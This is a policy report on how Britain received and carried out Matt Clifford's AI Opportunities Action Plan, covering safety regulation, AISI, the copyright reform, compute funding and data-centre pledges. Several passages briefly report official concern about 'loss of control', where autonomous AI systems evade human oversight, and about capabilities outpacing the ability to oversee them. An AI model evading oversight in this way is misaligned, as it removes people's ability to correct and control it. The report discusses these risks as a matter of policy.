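# Reception and criticism of Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan

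## What did the plan recommend, who welcomed it, and did it say enough about safety?

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is an independent report with 50 recommendations on how Britain could use artificial intelligence to raise growth and improve public services. The British government published it on 13 January 2025 and said the same day that it would take the recommendations forward. Its author, Matt Clifford, is a technology investor who co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that helps people start companies. At the time he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky research for the state, and in 2023 he organised the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park for the previous, Conservative government. Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, commissioned him in July 2024, the month Labour came to power, according to Kyle's written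 statement to the UK Parliament, *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). Kyle's department, DSIT, led the plan's delivery.

### Three goals and a bet

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) groups Clifford's 50 recommendations under three goals. Thirty deal with foundations: computing power ("compute"), data, skilled people and regulation. Nineteen deal with adoption, mostly by the state, which the plan says should try out AI tools at small scale and then spread the ones that work. Only recommendation 50 falls under the last goal, making Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". It proposes a unit called UK Sovereign AI that could invest in companies, set up joint ventures, and offer firms public data, data centre sites and help hiring from abroad. In return, the unit should secure Britain some of the profits and some say in how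 the most capable ("frontier") models are governed.

Clifford said he did not think the market alone would pay for a British challenger to the leading firms in the next two or three years. He modelled the policy on the work of Japan's trade ministry and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s.

The plan rests on an argument that Clifford calls an "asymmetric bet". Nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years, but his reading was that experts, on balance, expected fast progress to continue. If progress slows instead, Britain will have paid for data centres and training courses somewhat early, but it will still gain from using today's tools. If the experts are right, a country with no stake in the technology would see other countries decide the future of its science and its work. Clifford argues that this second loss would be much bigger, so Britain should err on the side of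 investing.

Clifford judged the pace of progress well. He wrote that systems able to plan and act towards a goal would arrive "very soon", and by late 2026 such agents were common enough for ministers to be planning for serious incidents involving them. His case for investment is weaker on risk. He describes the cost of investing too much as money that earns less than hoped, and leaves out harm done by the systems themselves. Yet if rapid progress also makes serious accidents more likely, safety matters most in the same future in which the investment earns most, and the argument for spending on AI is also an argument for spending on its control. Clifford partly recognises this, since one of his reasons for wanting national champions is influence over the safety of future AI.

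The plan's estimates of AI's benefits are also less certain than they look. Clifford writes that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030, citing *Google's Impact in the UK*, a report by the consultancy Public First. His claim that AI assistants can free up to a fifth of an employee's time rests on interviews with business leaders. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, uses OECD productivity estimates and also reaches £400 billion, but as the top of its range after ten years. The two calculations are not strictly comparable, but Clifford's figure would require the gain to come in about half the time.

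### What the government agreed to

Keir Starmer, then prime minister, endorsed the plan in the foreword to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), a separate document with a table answering each recommendation. The government marked 47 of the 50 "Agree", so "accepted all 50" is a generous summary. Lawyers at the firm Taylor Wessing saw reservations on two, and the table marks two "Partially agree": recommendation 13, on a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, and recommendation 21, on using the visa system to attract graduates of top AI universities. The government gave no verdict on recommendation 24, on copyright, and noted only that it had launched a consultation.

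The government's commitments varied even among the recommendations it marked "agree". It promised to start work on a new machine in response to the recommendation to expand publicly funded AI supercomputers twentyfold by 2030. It gave the same answer to six recommendations on public data, saying that DSIT would "explore" how to take the idea forward. Its reply to Clifford's advice to procure smartly just restated the advice as something DSIT would do. Such responses are not unusual in a document published on the same day as the report it answers, but they make the government's acceptance in January 2025 weak evidence of what it would later do.

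### The welcome, and who stood to gain

Technology companies and their trade association, techUK, welcomed the plan, and the government announced £14 billion in investment pledges from companies alongside it. The Royal Academy of Engineering, BCS (the professional body for computing), the Open Data Institute and the magazine *Computer Weekly* also supported it, but with more caveats.

The industry had good reason to be pleased. Clifford's first principle, which he meant as a test for every measure in the plan, was that government should be "on the side of innovators". Data centre builders would get faster planning decisions and quicker access to power in the new AI Growth Zones. AI vendors would meet regularly with officials to present upcoming products and hear what the state wanted to buy. Developers would get more favourable copyright rules. Clifford also named several likely beneficiaries,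 listing the London offices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among Britain's existing strengths.

That interest does not make the welcome insincere or the plan wrong, and some of the plan's proposals would have annoyed large suppliers. Clifford wanted the public supercomputers to use hardware from several makers so that the state would not be locked in to one vendor. He also wanted tenders that let new firms compete, open-source code where possible, and contracts that required suppliers to keep looking for newer technology and adopt it. Start-ups stood to gain most from these proposals. The professional bodies had less to sell, though the plan also favoured causes close to their work, such as training tens of thousands more AI specialists and releasing more public data.

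### How much the plan contains on safety

The software consultancy Scott Logic and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey were among those who thought the plan gave safety too little attention. Nearly all the relevant text is in one short part of the plan, on regulation, safety and assurance, so readers can check this criticism for themselves.

Recommendation 23 is the plan's strongest item on safety. Clifford asks the government to keep funding and enlarging the AI Safety Institute (AISI), the state body that tests advanced models, and to widen its research. He says it is "essential to act quickly" to make clear how frontier models will be regulated, and that any such regulation should, as a top priority, preserve the trust and collaboration AISI has built up. This last point looked minor in January 2025, but by the end of 2026 ministers and officials were using much the same argument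 for having no law at all.

The next few recommendations concern the regulators that already oversee areas such as medicines, transport or finance. Clifford wants the government to pay for them to build up AI expertise (25), tell them in its official guidance to enable "safe AI innovation" (26), and have them set up sandboxes, which let firms try out products under supervision (27). Recommendation 29 would fund assurance, meaning tools and services that check whether an AI system works as its maker claims. A regulator that understands AI is better placed to spot a dangerous product, so these are safety measures of a sort. But Clifford presents nearly all of them as ways to speed up adoption. He writes that government must protect citizens from the most significant risks without blocking AI's potential.

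The critics' best evidence is Recommendation 28, which would require every regulator to publish each year how it had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI, with figures such as the time it took to decide on licences. Clifford did not recommend that regulators also publish the harms they prevented or missed. If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, he wanted the government to consider a central body with a mandate to do so and a "higher risk tolerance". This body could issue pilot licences that override a sector's rules, and it would take on liability for whatever went wrong.

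Under such a licence, a hospital might try a diagnostic tool on patients before the medicines regulator had cleared it, and taxpayers would presumably pay if someone came to harm. Clifford did qualify the idea, saying that the evidence should come first and that the body could begin with small pilots for specific uses. Even so, the proposal would move decisions about risk from people who know the sector to people whose job is to promote growth.

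The government's response to recommendation 28 omits the central body and weakens the reporting duty, so that departments would only "request" reports from regulators with significant AI activities. The government returned to the underlying idea in October 2025, when it proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in which companies could test products while some rules were temporarily relaxed.

A decent reply to the critics is that a plan for AI's opportunities need not also set out the safety rules. Kyle had asked for such a plan, and he told Parliament that Britain had led the world on AI safety and could now use that position to lead on the benefits. Clifford, who ran the Bletchley summit, listed the safety institute among the country's existing strengths and did not need to propose it again.

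The reply works only if somebody is writing rules for AI. In January 2025, responding to recommendation 23, the government promised to consult on a law to address the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models. It also said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. The delivery date listed in the table was spring 2025.

### The institute grew and the law did not come

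AISI has gained standing and money over the past two years. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This was a loss for people who saw unfair treatment by algorithms as a safety issue, but work on the dangers of the most powerful models continued. By October 2026 the institute had more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Later that month HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems and develop technical standards. So the government has carried out the first half of recommendation 23, which was to support and grow the institute.

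Starmer was still prime minister on 8 June 2026, as Moore (2026) reported from London Tech Week in *Keir Starmer says the UK is "on the precipice of something truly extraordinary"*. By September Andy Burnham had replaced him as Labour leader and prime minister. Burnham gave Narayan a seat in the cabinet and promised to make AI a central theme of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Narayan did not bring the promised bill. He told the Labour Party conference in September that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence (AI that could escape human control), because it lacked the power supply and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model there. John Buyers, an AI partner at the law firm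 CMS, thought this overstated the legal position, since a developer who trains on unlicensed work risks a civil lawsuit rather than breaking a ban. Clifford's plan also aims to build more data centres and make training easier, so if it succeeded, it would remove the barriers Narayan cited.

On 12 October Narayan took a different tone, saying "We will legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The document announced that ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the defences of essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The government would also explore using the bill against loss of control, where autonomous systems evade human oversight, and would look at how to identify and report near misses.

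The government soon tabled a new clause. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, explained that if an energy company, for example, relied on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. These powers would be substantial, but they would reach developers only through their customers, and so would fall some way short of the frontier law that the government had promised to consult on. At the end of November the government still said it would pass the bill.

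The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, wanted much more. In November it found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that AISI "is not a regulator". The institute has access to models because companies allow it. That arrangement does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee listed ten gaps, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting, independent checks on companies' safety claims and a power to halt deployment. Like Clifford, the MPs hold that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, but they conclude that trust requires legal duties, whereas he asked for clarity and left the form open.

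On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun the ability to oversee and control them. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter aloud to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question prime ministers. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

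In response, he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI stays a force for good, out of the hands of bad actors. He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. The same evening, his office published a two-page letter to the MPs, Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*.

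Two of the guardrails, incident reporting and independent checks, address gaps that Byrne's committee wanted Parliament to fill. Burnham offered them as principles for other governments to agree to. The next day, Khan (2026) pointed out in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that Labour was still refusing to commit to new laws.

The clearest explanation came on 6 December from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, who said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty because Britain might lose access to the frontier models if it passed such a law. No country could do it alone, he said. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, also relayed a *Guardian* report that officials feared AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. These concerns extend Clifford's proviso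 about preserving trust and collaboration into a case against legislating.

The best figures to hand on the likelihood of that loss come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. It found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Smith cites these figures to show that regulation slows access, and they may. But the EU has a binding law on general-purpose models and Britain does not, and the gap between them is four percentage points, some of which may have other causes. Because the figures cover public releases, they also don't show whether companies would stop giving AISI early access to their models. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

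## Why did the copyright recommendation meet such resistance, and what became of it?

Copyright is another area where the government signalled a change in the law in January 2025 but had not made one by December 2026. In recommendation 24 of the plan, Clifford asked ministers to make Britain's rules on text and data mining (TDM) "at least as competitive as the EU". TDM means copying works so that software can analyse them, including to train AI models. The practical question was whether a company could train a model on books, songs and pictures without asking the copyright owners. Clifford argued that uncertainty about intellectual property "is hindering innovation and undermining our broader ambitions for AI", and was also holding back the creative industries.

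In Recommendation 13, Clifford proposed a dataset of British media, with the copyright cleared in advance, that the country could license to AI developers around the world. He suggested building it with bodies such as the BBC, the British Library, the National Archives and the Natural History Museum. Rights holders had little reason to object to a scheme in which developers pay. But it fit poorly with the copyright recommendation, because a developer that is allowed to copy much of the internet for free will pay for a licensed collection only if it contains material that is hard to find elsewhere.

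### How the law works, and the four options

Training an AI model raises copyright issues because the developer has to copy works before the model can learn from them. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the developer downloads the works and then usually makes more copies while cleaning and formatting them. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who makes such copies in Britain needs the copyright owner's permission unless an exception applies.

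Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so several countries let software copy works to extract the facts and patterns in them. Britain has had such an exception since 2014, but only for non-commercial research. The last Conservative government tried to widen it, gave up, and then failed to broker a voluntary deal, according to Mishcon de Reya's *UK government launches AI Opportunities Action Plan*.

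The EU goes further, with one exception for scientific research and another that lets anyone mine works for any purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. In the United States, developers mostly rely on "fair use", a defence that courts judge case by case. Copyright is also territorial, so the law that applies depends on where the copying happens, not where the author lives.

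In December 2024, four weeks before the plan appeared, the government opened a consultation on four options. Suppose a novelist has put her latest book on her website for anyone to read, and a company wants to train a commercial model on it in Britain.

- Option 0 was to leave the law alone. The company would need her permission, and she could sue if it went ahead without asking, provided she found out.
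- Option 1 was to strengthen copyright. The company would still need her permission, but developers would also have to be more open about what they had trained on. Models trained abroad would have to comply with British copyright law before anyone could offer them here, so this was the only option that would help her against a company that copied her book in California.
- Option 2 was a broad exception. The company could copy the book without asking or paying, and she could stop it only by restricting access to her site.
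- Option 3 was an exception with an opt-out. The company could copy the book unless she had reserved her rights in machine-readable form, and developers would have to disclose more about their sources.

The government said that it preferred option 3, which closely resembles the EU's rule.

### What the creative industries objected to

The Creative Rights in AI Coalition had formed that December. Its members included more than 30 trade bodies, among them the Publishers Association and the Society of Authors, according to The Bookseller's *Creative Rights in AI Coalition criticises government for blindly following EU stance*. The coalition attacked recommendation 24 the week the plan came out. So did the BPI, which represents record labels; Pact, which represents independent television and film producers; and PCAM, whose members write and produce music for advertising, film and television.

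Some of the anger was about timing, since the consultation had six weeks left to run. Complete Music Update (2025) observed that the plan implied ministers had already picked an option. Ministers had named their preferred option in December, so the plan did not reveal it. Starmer's promise that week to take forward every recommendation was harder to reconcile with an open consultation. In its written response, the UK government did not say whether it accepted recommendation 24, but it listed the delivery date as the end of 2024, apparently counting the opening of the consultation as delivery.

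The critics also thought the EU was a poor model because an opt-out puts the work on the author. Our novelist would have to learn which signals count, keep them up to date, and worry about copies of her book on sites she does not control. If she blocked the wrong web crawler, her site could disappear from search results. The Creators' Rights Alliance told the consultation that opting out would be "impossible" for people with large numbers of works.

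Supporters of the EU approach concede some of this. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta helped to fund, defends the opt-out as a reasonable compromise but says it needs clear, standardised reservations to be effective. The EU's position was also unsettled. In January 2026 a committee of the European Parliament backed proposals for full transparency and fair payment when AI companies use copyright work. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update* (2026) concluded that the EU's position was changing too much for Britain to align with it.

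The Creative Rights in AI Coalition objected most bluntly to Clifford's premise, saying, "There is no 'uncertainty' in the UK text and data mining regime." It argued that commercial mining without a licence was plainly illegal, and that the only doubt was about who had been using British work and how they had obtained it.

### Was the law uncertain?

The coalition was largely right about training in Britain. Some developers have pointed to the research exception, or to the one for temporary copies such as those in a web browser's cache, but commercial developers would struggle to meet the conditions of either. The government itself says that a developer who copies works in Britain to train a commercial model will typically need licences.

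The difficult questions are about models trained outside Britain. The High Court considered one of them in 2025, in a case the picture agency Getty Images had brought against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain, so the court did not decide whether a company needs a licence to train a model there.

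The remaining question was whether Stability had broken the law by supplying the finished model. British law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" if you know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. The judge held that a model could in principle be such a copy even if its developer had trained it abroad, but only if it contained or reproduced a copyrighted work. Getty had no evidence that Stable Diffusion did, so it lost on this point.

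Another model could fail the same test. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorised them. Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, though Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* warned against expecting a complete answer.

Clifford's "uncertainty" therefore fairly describes the law on imported models, which matters a great deal because companies train most of the leading models abroad. But his proposed solution, an exception like the EU's, would not have resolved that uncertainty. Such an exception permits copying for analysis, and the government accepted that it would leave the rules on importing infringing copies unchanged.

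### The case for changing it anyway

Many developers objected more to the rules themselves than to uncertainty about them. OpenAI, which later cited regulation among its reasons for pausing its Stargate UK data centre project, told the consultation that companies need legal certainty before they invest billions. It said fair use was one reason it could invest in America. Anthropic supported option 2, saying this option would help with safety and competition as well as building better models.

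The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, argued that developers would train on British work whatever Parliament did, and that the only difference would be whether Britain got the economic benefit. This is a good reason not to expect British copyright law to protect British authors worldwide, but a weaker reason to expect a new exception to bring the training to Britain. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its impact assessment of the four options, calls copyright a significant constraint on training general-purpose models in Britain. Officials knew of no frontier model trained in a British data centre. But companies also choose locations for their computing power and energy prices, and the government thought an opt-out exception might not be decisive for many of them.

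The case for a copyright exception is stronger for small firms. British start-ups often take an existing model and train it further on specialist material, such as medical data or case law. They are less able than Google to move that work to a country with looser copyright law, so British law constrains them more. Life sciences companies made a similar argument about research, saying that anyone who has lawfully acquired information should be free to analyse it by machine. However, an exception would not open up datasets that their owners keep private.

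Option 3 was meant to be the compromise, but several large developers expected so many people to opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. Many artists, by contrast, expected opting out to be so difficult that the exception would amount to option 2. The government eventually admitted that it could not forecast how many works would remain available.

### How the preferred option died

The dispute moved to Parliament in 2025, during debate on the government's Data (Use and Access) Bill. Beeban Kidron, a film director and crossbench peer, led attempts in the House of Lords to make AI developers disclose the copyright works they used. The Lords repeatedly backed her amendments, but the Commons, where the government had a large majority, kept removing them. Paul McCartney and Elton John were the best-known opponents of the opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright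 Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

In a modest compromise, the Act left copyright law unchanged but required the government to publish an economic assessment of the four options and a wider report by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026).

By then officials had read 11,520 responses to the consultation. Of the respondents, 81% preferred option 1, 10% preferred option 0 and only 3% preferred the government's favourite. Option 2 had the least support. Most responses came from the creative sector, and many followed campaigners' templates, so the figures don't measure public opinion, but they do show how few organisations were willing to defend the compromise. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee added to the pressure in March 2026 with a report calling for a licensing-first approach, in which developers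 negotiate and pay for what they use.

On 18 March the UK government announced that an exception with an opt-out was no longer its "preferred way forward", but it did not choose an alternative. It declined to pursue option 2 "at this time" and turned down the part of option 1 that would have applied British rules to models trained abroad. Ministers feared that some companies would withdraw their models from Britain, as Reynolds later feared they would if Parliament passed a safety law. The government said it would gather evidence and consider other ideas, including a narrower exception for scientific research. Lawyers at Addleshaw Goddard called the report "essentially a pause and reset".

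The evidence was thin, as the impact assessment put no monetary value on the costs and benefits of any option. It valued the creative industries at £146 billion a year and the AI sector at about £12 billion. That gap is a weaker argument for siding with the artists than it looks, because £62 billion of the creative total comes from software and computer services, including some AI companies.

For the novelist, the result is option 0. A company that wants to train on her book in Britain still needs her permission, but she has no new right to find out whether it has used the book, and no new claim against a company that trained on it abroad. Licensing might bring her a little money. HarperCollins reportedly offered its authors a deal worth $5,000 per title, split equally between author and publisher.

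### Where the two recommendations stand

Recommendation 24 is one of the clearest failures in the plan's delivery. CMS's *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that the government's January 2026 progress dashboard marked reform of the text and data mining rules as "yet to begin". The label understated the work of officials, who had spent a year on the consultation, but the law itself had not changed.

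Recommendation 13 did better, although the government had only partially agreed to it. In June 2025 ministers announced a Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where institutions can sell or license digitised cultural material. The UK government reported that by January 2026 it was in a pilot phase with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum from Clifford's list. The exchange follows Clifford's principle, though it is not quite the single dataset he had in mind and the pilot is still far from licensing "at scale".

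The Burnham government has not revived the opt-out or put a law in its place. In August 2026 it responded to Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data, by promising to look at best practice on transparency. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons committee on culture and media, asked in the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026) which minister was now in charge of the subject. She also asked when the government would open the consultation it had planned for the summer on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face).

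Ministers also have less reason to hurry than they did in January 2025, now that Narayan counts strict copyright law among Britain's safeguards against superintelligence.

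## Has the plan been funded and delivered, and does it leave Britain dependent on US companies?

Many of the plan's recommendations needed money, but Clifford did not estimate their total cost. He came closest in recommendation 1, where he asked for a long-term plan for AI infrastructure within six months, "backed by a 10-year investment commitment". In recommendation 2 he asked for at least twenty times more capacity in the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded supercomputers that UK researchers and small firms can use for AI. He said this would not take twenty times the investment if the government bought well, because hardware keeps improving.

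### Public money, cut and then restored

The Open Data Institute was among those who doubted early on that the government would fund the plan, and the government's record gave them reason to. Soon after taking office in 2024, Labour shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had promised for computing, as DSIT confirmed in ITPro's *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government*. £800 million was for an "exascale" supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and £500 million was for the AIRR. DSIT defended the decision in TechRadar's *UK government cancels £1bn AI investment plan*, saying the previous government had never allocated the money in its budget. techUK welcomed the plan but observed in *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan* that Clifford was "more reserved" about publicly owned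 compute than earlier policy had been.

The UK government then restored much of the money. By January 2026 it had committed £2 billion to public compute up to 2030 and £750 million to a new national supercomputer, again in Edinburgh, but these figures overlap. The government's One Year On progress report, published on 29 January 2026, describes the £2 billion as the money for expanding compute twentyfold. But Narayan told Parliament in April that "up to £2 billion" would also pay for the Edinburgh machine, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the whole £750 million comes out of that sum, about £1.25 billion is left for the AIRR and everything else. Clifford's review had not looked at supercomputers for work other than AI, and he had asked the government to settle that question separately.

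The delay has hurt researchers who use the existing national machine, ARCHER2. The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026) found that DSIT and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, were "too slow to replace ageing supercomputers" and until recently had no overall strategy for computing. The auditors expected ARCHER2 to close 13 months before its replacement could start, though UKRI thinks it can limit the consequences. They describe a slow process more than a single bad decision, but shelving the exascale machine probably made the delay worse.

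Clifford did not get the ten-year funding commitment he asked for either, since the £2 billion runs only to 2030. Governments rarely commit money for that long. The National Audit Office found only two DSIT-sponsored programmes with budgets extending beyond the current Spending Review period. One is the National Quantum Computing Centre, which has at least £287 million over ten years, so the Treasury can make ten-year commitments if it chooses.

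### What the companies promised

Two companies pledged almost all of the £14 billion of private investment announced with the plan. Vantage Data Centers, an American developer, said it would spend £12 billion on British sites, and Nscale, a young British firm that builds AI data centres, said it would spend about £2 billion. Kyndryl, an American IT services company, promised up to 1,000 jobs in Liverpool.

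By DSIT's own tally, companies had pledged £68 billion between the plan's publication and January 2026, or £34 for every pound the government had committed to public compute. Most of the plan's infrastructure therefore depends on companies keeping these pledges, which can be anything from signed contracts to statements of intent. Ministers were not always careful to distinguish pledges from actual investment. The One Year On report credits the five AI Growth Zones with "generating £28.2 billion in investment", though it lists moving the zones "from designation to delivery" as the next task.

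In March 2026 the *Guardian* published an investigation into these promises. According to Capacity's *UK AI data centre investments* (2026), the newspaper described the sector as "riddled" with "phantom investments", argued that some of the money might not be new, and could not account for some of the jobs. The government rejected the findings.

Nscale announced a data centre in Loughton, Essex, on the day the plan came out and hoped to finish it by the end of 2026. Starmer called it the "largest UK sovereign AI data centre", but in September 2025, during Donald Trump's state visit, Microsoft agreed to lease computing capacity there. The following spring, the land was still a scaffolding yard, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*, which described the timetable as ambitious from the start.

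Builders have to start with whatever is on the land, so the scaffolding yard at Loughton does not prove that the investment is imaginary. The site had had outline planning approval since 2024. Nscale said it had moved the date to early 2027 to install newer Nvidia chips, and it had raised the power requirement by half, to 50 megawatts, according to Eastern Eye's *Microsoft-backed AI data centre faces opposition over power demands and bill fears*. Ministers still wanted the project. BTW Media's *Nscale and Microsoft £22bn AI project delayed to 2027 after redesign* reported that the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, had written to the local council to support it, calling it important to Britain's technology partnership with the United States.

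On 19 October 2026 Microsoft confirmed that it had pulled out of its AI data centre deal with Nscale. British media reported that grid officials had told Nscale the Loughton site would have no power until the 2030s, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", said it remained committed to the site, and was looking for other sources of power.

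The project had a buyer, a design and planning approval, but its completion date was not credible. The effect on the wider investment total is harder to judge. Microsoft said its decision concerned "a single site", and a person familiar with the matter told the news agency AFP that Loughton was a small part of the company's agreements with Nscale. Microsoft could still invest most of the £22 billion it has promised Britain.

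In July the *Guardian* also found that the developers of a scheme in rural Scotland had misrepresented their plans to bring in a nuclear reactor's worth of power, according to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026). O'Malley (2026), in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, complains that some of the newspaper's claims about data centres lack important context, though he concedes they are "not exactly wrong". The context he wants would probably include, for the pledges, how often large building projects fall behind schedule. That would make Loughton look more ordinary, but it would also be a reason for ministers not to add up promises and present them as investment.

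### Stargate UK

Stargate is OpenAI's programme to build giant data centres in the United States, on which it promised to spend $500 billion. In September 2025, also during Trump's visit, OpenAI, Nscale and Nvidia announced a much smaller British version. OpenAI would begin with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips at several sites. The most important site was at Cobalt Park, a business park in North Tyneside that the government made part of an AI Growth Zone during the visit.

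OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. In July the *Guardian* reported that the company had apparently never visited Cobalt Park before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*). According to a Chinese summary of the same investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), people familiar with the preparations said that shortly before the visit the government hurriedly asked Nscale and OpenAI to work together at Cobalt Park because it needed something big to announce. One said the project never had a real chance of being built.

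These sources are anonymous, and some may have had reasons to shift the blame onto ministers. Records that the *Guardian* obtained under freedom of information law are stronger evidence. They showed no meeting between the local authorities and either OpenAI or Nscale. Nvidia did meet the regional authority overseeing the site, but only in February 2026, five months after the announcement. Nscale said its chief commercial officer had been to North Tyneside, but did not say whether he met any officials. Nscale's absence from the records is more significant than OpenAI's, because OpenAI would have been renting computing power from Nscale and one would not necessarily expect its staff to inspect the land.

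The government had advertised £30 billion in "potential" investment, but £20 billion of it was hypothetical. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that DSIT has described a £20 billion figure for the North East zone as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The paper's pseudonymous author advised on the research that uncovered this.

OpenAI says it is still evaluating Stargate UK and will go ahead when energy costs and regulation allow, but AFP wrote in an October report on Loughton that the company had withdrawn. Clifford bears little of the blame. He had asked ministers to nominate at least one zone quickly and work with local regions to secure support for others, and in North Tyneside the announcement seems to have come before much of that work was done.

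### Thirty-eight out of fifty

In January 2026 Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as technology secretary, wrote that the government had "met 38 of the 50 actions – three-quarters of the Plan". Her department, which led the delivery, made that assessment itself.

The introduction to the same report says, slightly differently, that the government had "met our commitments" against 38 actions. Those commitments, made in January 2025, were often weaker than what Clifford had asked for. For example, the government promised to "explore" several of the data recommendations, which a department could do without carrying them out. The figure of 38 is therefore best read as a count of commitments met.

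Some of what the government delivered is substantial. AI tools now help read a third of NHS chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. The government and the Wellcome Trust have committed up to £600 million to a single secure point of access for health data. The government and industry have also delivered more than a million free AI courses, though that figure does not measure what anyone learned.

Twelve actions remained unmet, among them the copyright reform.

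Progress on public compute looks different depending on whether it is measured by growth or against the target. The UK government reported that capacity rose tenfold between 2024 and 2025, from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second). The 2025 figure was 5% of the 420 exaFLOPs targeted for 2030.

Nearly all of that growth came from one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which the government switched on in July 2025. The previous government had commissioned it, so it would have arrived without Clifford's plan. The target is exactly twenty times 21, which suggests that officials included Isambard-AI in their starting capacity. If so, the twentyfold expansion that Clifford recommended had hardly begun by January 2026, though the One Year On report describes the launch of Isambard-AI as part of "making good" on it.

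The next step was to make the Cambridge supercomputer six times more powerful by spring 2026. All public AI machines together had only 2 exaFLOPs in 2024, so the upgrade can add about 10 at most, bringing the total to roughly 7% of the target. Capacity would have to double about every 14 months to grow from 21 exaFLOPs to 420 by the end of 2030. That is possible, because each new supercomputer adds a lot of capacity at once and newer chips do more for the same money, but most of the increase would have to come in the last few years, when the £2 billion will be running out.

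### Who owns the computers

Clifford divided the computing power Britain needs into three kinds. "Sovereign" compute is owned or allocated by the public sector, so ministers can direct it to research, to start-ups, or to critical services if the market is disrupted. "Domestic" compute is in Britain, but private companies own and run it. "International" compute is abroad, and Britain would use it under agreements with friendly countries. He thought sovereign compute would "almost certainly" be the smallest of the three, and that attracting private and foreign capital was critical for domestic compute.

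By these definitions Loughton was never sovereign, although Starmer called it that. It counts as domestic because a private company planned to build it and lease capacity to Microsoft. The distinction matters because a government can decide what runs on a computer it controls, but Microsoft could leave Loughton when the site no longer suited it.

The technology columnist John Naughton and the researcher Megan Kirkwood criticised the plan's reliance on American companies. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a report from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that the government pays for research, data centres and training, but public bodies then buy their AI services from foreign providers. According to the report, British researchers and start-ups therefore lack customers at home, and their work ends up benefiting businesses overseas. It says public spending thus "entrenches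 the dependencies a sovereign AI strategy should seek to reduce".

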